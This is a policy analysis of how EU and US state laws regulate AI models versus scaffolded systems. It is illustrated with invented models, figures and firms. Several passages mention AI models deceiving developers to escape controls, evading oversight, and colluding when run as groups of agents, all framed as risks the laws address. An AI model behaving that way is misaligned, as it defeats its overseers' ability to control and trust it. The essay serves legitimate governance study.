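Under *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable methods such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model also enters the class if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, considering criteria in Annex XIII. These include evaluations of the model, its number of users, its scalability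 and its access to tools.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model is less capable than the Act presumes. But the European Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a highly capable model from the systemic-risk class. Harding and Sharadin similarly treat content filters as leaving a model's general ability intact.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties. The provider of a model with systemic risk can't use these exemptions. Article 55 also requires that provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure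 against attack.

### A product that matches a larger model

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Heron, with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Heron, or 60% of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival's model, Osprey, took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Fairlead, a firm in Rotterdam, buys access to Heron and builds a product that looks for security flaws in its customers' software. It adds a search tool for published reports of flaws, a protected environment where the model can run code, and a loop that starts 40 instances of Heron on different parts of a program. On a test with 100 planted flaws, Heron finds 30 in a single conversation, Osprey finds 60, and Fairlead's product finds 62. These numbers are invented, but groups of agents have made comparable gains on tasks that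 are easy to split up.

Heron almost certainly counts as a general-purpose model under the Commission's usual criterion, which is more than 10²³ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, images or video. Its developer therefore has the basic duties. Osprey's developer also has the Article 55 duties, even if most customers use Osprey for low-risk tasks such as writing birthday messages.

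Fairlead owes neither set of duties, because it provides a system, not a model. Its duties depend on whether the system is "high-risk". According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, this class covers safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A tool that checks ordinary business software is probably not high-risk. If the product chats with customers, Fairlead has to tell them they are dealing with AI. This duty does not depend on how many flaws the product finds.

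Suppose Fairlead also sells a tool that ranks job applicants, using one instance of Heron and a short prompt. This system is much simpler, but hiring is on the list, so Fairlead will have to manage the tool's risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses the tool will have duties too. These duties make sense because a crude hiring tool can treat thousands of people unfairly. But neither of the Act's main tests measures what Fairlead's flaw-finding system can do, because the one for models is based on training and the one for systems is based on use.

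The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding", and it could still designate Heron by the second route. The new duties would fall on Heron's developer, although Fairlead built the scaffold, and would apply to Heron in every other product too.

To compare Heron with the most advanced models, the Commission would also have to choose the test conditions. Heron finds 62 flaws when run in Fairlead's scaffold, about as many as Osprey finds in a single conversation (60). But if Osprey would find 85 when run in the same scaffold, Heron doesn't match it under equal conditions. The definition in Article 3 refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models but doesn't specify a scaffold. The Commission's comparison could go wrong in the same way as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6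 Astra with its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3.

Different regulators would supervise the two companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most systems. If Heron's developer sold the flaw-finding product itself, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the product.

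### When a customer becomes a model provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, Fairlead becomes the provider of a model if it modifies Heron in a way that significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such a change is hard to judge, the guidelines offer an indicative rule that the firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For Heron, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

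If the firm can't know or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for a model without systemic risk, and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk.

Suppose Fairlead obtains a copy of Heron's weights and sells what it makes in the EU. The rules then give these results:

| What Fairlead does | Training FLOP added | Provider of a model? |
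|---|---|---|
| Adds tools, retrieval and 40 instances | 0 | No |
| Fine-tunes Heron, knowing its training figure | 5 × 10²² | No |
| Does the same without being able to know or estimate the figure | 5 × 10²² | Yes |
| Trains Heron much further | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Trains Heron further still | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes, with presumed systemic risk |
| Builds on Heron after its developer has clearly excluded the EU market | 0 | Yes |

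The second and third rows describe the same training and resulting weights. Fairlead's status differs only because the fallback limit is one-sixtieth of the ordinary limit for Heron. A firm that knows Heron's parameter and token counts could make the estimate itself, so the case in the third row should be rare when developers publish those numbers.

In the fifth row, the earlier training also counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so Fairlead would owe the Article 55 duties. In the fourth row, Fairlead's duties cover only the modification, so it could add details of its own training data to Heron's documentation instead of describing the whole model again.

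The rule in the last row prevents a company from avoiding the model rules by selling only outside Europe. If Heron's developer forbids its use in the EU and Fairlead puts it into a European product, the Commission treats Fairlead as Heron's provider, even though Fairlead hasn't changed any weights.

When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it is less clear which of the two modified the model. The developer keeps control of the weights, and the European Commission says this may be important in deciding.

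The first row matters most for the flaw-finding product. The product's scaffold more than doubled the number of flaws found, which most people would call a significant change in capability. But the Commission applies that standard to modifications of the model, and a scaffold leaves the model unchanged. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* likewise distinguishes modifying a model from putting it into a system, which usually brings only system duties. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a court would have to read "modification" very broadly to include adding a search tool and a loop.

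For systems, by contrast, the Act defines a *substantial modification* as an unplanned change that affects whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements or that alters the purpose for which it was assessed, regardless of how much computation the change uses. Rewriting the hiring tool's prompt could qualify, while months of extra training might not if the provider had planned for it.

### How the scaffold comes back in

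The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and excludes systems. But signatories agree that their risk assessments should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, how a system around the model will be built, what "other software" the model may become part of, and how much computation it can use when it runs.

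An appendix applies this to testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both the model's expected use and the means of people who might misuse it. These methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and more computation per task.

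In the earlier notation, the provider has to look for high scores s(m, c) across the setups c that customers and attackers could plausibly build. A low score in one plain setup, such as one without tools, isn't enough. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, and it makes sense for safety because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works.

Osprey's developer should therefore test it with something like Fairlead's scaffold, though how far to go is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute found that some biological and chemical weapons evaluations already reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Fairlead runs 40 instances and gives them a way to check their findings, so a test with five attempts could miss much of what such a product would find.

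Nobody has to run these tests on Heron, because the Code requires them only for models in the systemic-risk class. Heron's training computation is too low to place it in that class, unless the Commission considers other factors. A scaffold can therefore make the assessment of a large model stricter, but it does little to bring a smaller model under assessment.

### What the EU can enforce now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. As Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

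The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq reports that some requests covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, while more than 30 companies had to explain missing summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties.

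An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fairlead therefore has until December 2027 to prepare its hiring tool, though Heron's developer already has to answer the AI Office's questions. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

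### Whether the model is the right target

One reason to regulate models is that few companies make the most advanced ones. In early 2025, the European Commission counted only "a handful" that developed models with systemic risk, and estimated that training one at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Firms like Fairlead could number in the thousands, and each may change its scaffold every week. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few even for its present work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

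Training computation is also known early. Developers plan it before training starts, so they can work out whether a model will cross the threshold, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. Nobody could test Fairlead's product at that stage, because it wouldn't exist yet.

A correction to the model can also reach every product built on it. If Heron readily gives dangerous laboratory advice, its developer can retrain it once, whereas Fairlead can only filter the output of its own product. If only the developer holds the weights, no one else can protect them from theft.

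There is disagreement, however, about how early the Act begins to apply. It generally exempts research and testing before a release, though the Commission reads Article 55 as also covering risks from development. Four EU lawmakers say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects its internal market. This matters in practice because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation.

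The main objection to targeting models is that a capability can come from outside the weights, as Fairlead's did. Researchers at the policy centre GovAI have examined this problem more generally. Training computation can also understate what the weights themselves support, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. When a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation, the Commission's guidelines don't count the computation used to train the larger model. A small model distilled from Osprey could therefore gain some of its skill, while none of Osprey's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count towards the small model's total.

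Responsibility can also end up with a company that lacks the relevant knowledge. Fairlead knows that its product finds 62 flaws, while Heron's developer may see only a large number of requests from one customer. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a provider sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The EU has shelved the liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers accountable.

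The case for regulating models is strongest for dangers that the weights carry into every product, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens. It is weaker for abilities that need a particular scaffold, because the company that built the scaffold will usually discover them first. The EU could require such companies to report when their systems match the most advanced models on an agreed test. The test would have to fix the tools, the budget and the number of instances. Otherwise, Fairlead could avoid reporting by taking the test with 10 instances and selling the product with 40.

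## US state laws and the proposal to regulate developers instead of models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that, like the EU's, start from the computation used to train a model. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the EU's, and both invented models in the EU example, Heron and Osprey, fall below it. The developers of these models have no duties under the state laws unless they have also trained a model above the threshold. Fairlead, which built its flaw-finding product on Heron, has no duties under them either.

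### Three laws with almost the same definitions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or started to train one. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

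New York's RAISE Act originally combined a training computation threshold with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the final version uses the definition and much of the wording of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

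Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's fines for breaking these duties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

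The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The laws exclude information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model. Earlier chatbots therefore don't count as alternative sources, so the comparator is fixed, like the one in OpenAI's framework.

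The table compares the three laws, using the final texts from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Duty-holder | The company that trained the model, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, and large developers must file a disclosure statement | Same, and large developers need a yearly independent audit |
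| Scaffolds | Don't affect the trigger | Same | Same |
| Internal use | Large developers assess the risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Later modification | The developer's own further training counts towards the trigger | Same, and a change of owner requires a new disclosure statement | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
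| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

### Scaffolds, further training and internal use

California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of system, in words close to the EU's definition of an AI system. Scaffolds still don't count toward the trigger, because only training computation does. SB 315 leaves the term undefined, while another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, calls a model a "component of a system", which is closer to the EU's approach.

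Scaffolds do matter in deciding whether a risk counts. Suppose a developer releases Kestrel, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and Fairlead moves its flaw-finding product to Kestrel. Running unsupervised, the product breaks into a payment network and causes $2 billion in damage. All three laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If Kestrel wrote the attack, it surely contributed. If an ordinary script did the damage and Kestrel only wrote the status messages, it probably didn't. Fairlead has no duties in either case, since it hasn't trained a frontier model.

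A March 2025 New York State Senate version of the RAISE bill would have dealt with scaffolds more directly. It would have required developers to describe how they test whether a model could become dangerous when modified or combined with other software. The final Act does not include this requirement, although the EU's Code of Practice expects similar tests.

If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the company becomes a frontier developer. If a different company downloads the original weights and does the extra training, California and New York seem to count only the 3 × 10²⁵ operations that this company used itself. The finished model would then make neither company a frontier developer, even though its weights could be identical to those in the first case. Illinois has a shorter definition of a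 frontier developer, which a court might read differently.

An original developer may also know little about what others did to its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memorandum from Hochul that would have let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The final Act has no such clause, but it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

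The rules on internal use cover more than a rule about products would, because they require a large developer to assess the risks of using a frontier model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The incident rules are narrower. They cover certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. So an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not count as a critical safety incident.

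### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company

Dean Ball and the law scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that a law on advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

Their main example is SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Around that time, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers and does better with more time. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

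Training computation is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to generate training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computation used to run it might count as training. Each state could answer these questions differently, and a company could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold.

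Even a perfect measure of each model could miss risks that come from how a company combines its models. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. Other risks don't depend on any model's properties, such as the theft of a powerful training method or sabotage by an employee.

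Rules about models also need a test for when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing models, and requiring a full report after every small change would be unreasonable. The state laws leave much of this decision to the companies by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report. For example, OpenAI could reasonably be unsure whether switching on compaction for Astra would require one.

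Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies regularly report any major new capabilities they have found in their models or systems. Between reports, a company would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system, so nobody would need to decide whether a changed model counts as a new one.

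The proposal's illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. It would cover a startup that spent $1.5 billion on training and earned $100 million. Under the state laws, the same startup would be a frontier developer if its model passed the computation threshold, but the framework duty would not apply because its revenue is below $500 million.

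Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which the amount of computation used to train a model triggers duties that cover the whole company. The state laws work roughly this way. A company becomes subject to them by training a large model, but its framework also has to cover security, internal governance and internal use.

### Small firms, open weights and vague duties

The spending trigger misses small firms with capable systems. Fairlead, for example, spends far less than $1 billion. Even if it spent more, the trigger wouldn't apply as long as all the money went on scaffolds, because the sample text covers only work intended to develop or train advanced models. This gap is awkward because the proposal starts from the observation that scaffolding and running time now supply much of a system's capability.

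Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous systems behind the frontier. If a manageable number of firms made them, lawmakers could write a separate company-based rule. If the capability spread much more widely, they say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in protecting infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, since new kinds of risk will probably appear at those companies first.

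California's legislature made a similar choice. It wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. While the bill was under consideration, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Models with downloadable weights are even harder to regulate. Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes the weights, and a stranger removes the safety training with a little fine-tuning. The developer had to publish a report before the release, but it can't take the weights back. Neither the state laws nor the proposed trigger applies to the stranger, who has spent almost nothing and has no revenue.

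A large company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. This worries Ball and Ramakrishnan less, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. The state laws do this for revenue by including affiliates' revenue in a company's total.

A duty can also be too general for anyone to check. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. A developer might promise to test models "with appropriate tools", which almost any test would satisfy. If it promised to run 40 instances with web search for 24 hours, an auditor could check the logs to see whether it had done so.

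California dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require them. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the reporting rules. The audit makes false claims riskier for developers, but it checks compliance rather than capability, so a developer with a vague framework may pass without testing its model in a demanding scaffold.

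DLA Piper (2026) reports that federal legislators have since circulated a draft that would have the government license such auditors. Licensing could improve the auditors, but they would still need something definite to check.

### Gains that don't come from the model

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain why testing a model before release may miss what people later do with it. They define *non-model gains* as capability improvements that don't come from a model's initial training or from standard further training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at GovAI.

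In the notation used for benchmark scores, most such gains have the form

G = s(m, c′) − s(m, c),

where the model m stays the same and the conditions around it change from c to c′. The match isn't exact, because Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which changes the weights. By the definitions used for models and systems here, that part of a "non-model" gain does come from a new model.

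*Inference gain* is a term for the effect of using more computation when a model runs. With a method that repeatedly combines several attempts, Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. A weaker model can therefore match or beat a stronger one, but the stronger one might do better again with the same method and amount of computation.

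*Systems gain* comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and groups of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Several outside groups have also built systems to find such flaws. Goemans and colleagues also cite a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code for cyber espionage in 2025. These cases show that scaffolded systems can do serious work, but the paper gives no results for the same models without their scaffolds, so the size of the gains is unclear. The crossed experiments on coding agents are better evidence of size, and the effects in them ranged from almost none to large.

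*Asset gain* comes from things the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or military hardware. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. Goemans and colleagues point to growing partnerships between AI companies and security agencies, and to earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation would have. That result suggests what secret data might do but doesn't measure its effect. Secrecy would also make a public test very difficult.

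### Four more places to put rules

Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for models and add others. *System governance* would apply to a firm whose product is much more capable than the model inside it. Fairlead would have to test its product and reduce its dangers, much as Heron's developer tests Heron. Most products built on models add little capability to them, so a regulator would have to find the few that add a lot.

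*Entity governance* is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It covers a company's reporting lines, safety committees and internal reviews, and could require an extra review before the company releases a scaffold that unlocks a new ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that it works poorly for open weights, that licences could protect established companies from competitors, and that the duties could become mere paperwork.

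*Agent governance* would limit what an agent may access, give each agent a traceable identity, and set rules for how agents communicate. It would also require testing agents together, because testing single instances can miss collusion and poor coordination.

*Cloud governance* would rely on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers. They could check who their customers are, or look for a sudden rise in computation together with signs of dangerous content. If someone ran 4,000 instances of Heron against other people's networks, the provider might notice before anyone else. But it might see nothing unusual, since many lawful customers run large jobs. Reading customers' data also raises serious privacy problems. Goemans and colleagues say nobody has studied in depth whether this could work.

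These proposals would spread responsibility beyond model developers, which could suit Google DeepMind. But Google also sells cloud computing and builds systems, so it would have duties at almost every level.

### Whether model rules fail or fall short

Goemans and colleagues ask for rules that complement those on models, and their evidence supports no more than that. Google built Big Sleep itself, and the espionage group built its scaffold around Anthropic's product. In both cases, rules on models could still apply to a company that was able to test the system or cut off access. Goemans and colleagues also discuss the objection that many impressive scaffolds use models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can do dangerous things as cheaper models improve, even if the best model still sets the upper limit.

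Developers can repair part of the gap with better tests. Nobody can search every possible scaffold, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. If C(R, t) is the set of setups that someone with budget R could build in time t, the developer would estimate

max s(m, c) for c in C(R, t).

A developer could repeat the estimate after release, when outsiders publish new methods. This makes the claim about the model more exact because it specifies who is trying and what resources they have.

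The Qwen3-4B result is the most troubling for rules that regulate models, because better tests don't help if nobody has to run them. By the estimate used for Heron, a model of that size would need more than 4,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If small models like this became dangerous with enough running time, they would all fall below the state thresholds. Qwen3-4B's match with o3-mini shows how this could happen, though it doesn't show that it has.

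### Accuracy, timing and the number of companies

A rule for finished systems can be based on what a system does, but it can apply only after someone has built the system. A developer knows its research budget in advance, just as it knows its planned training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier.

Rules about uses can reach far more people than lawmakers intend. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Most small businesses also couldn't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and some harm could occur before any customer used the model.

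California will have to revisit this trade-off when it reviews its law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on a score for Fairlead's product would do badly on all three criteria, because Fairlead can't know the score before building the product, the score depends on the tools and the number of instances, and outsiders can't verify it without access to the scaffold.
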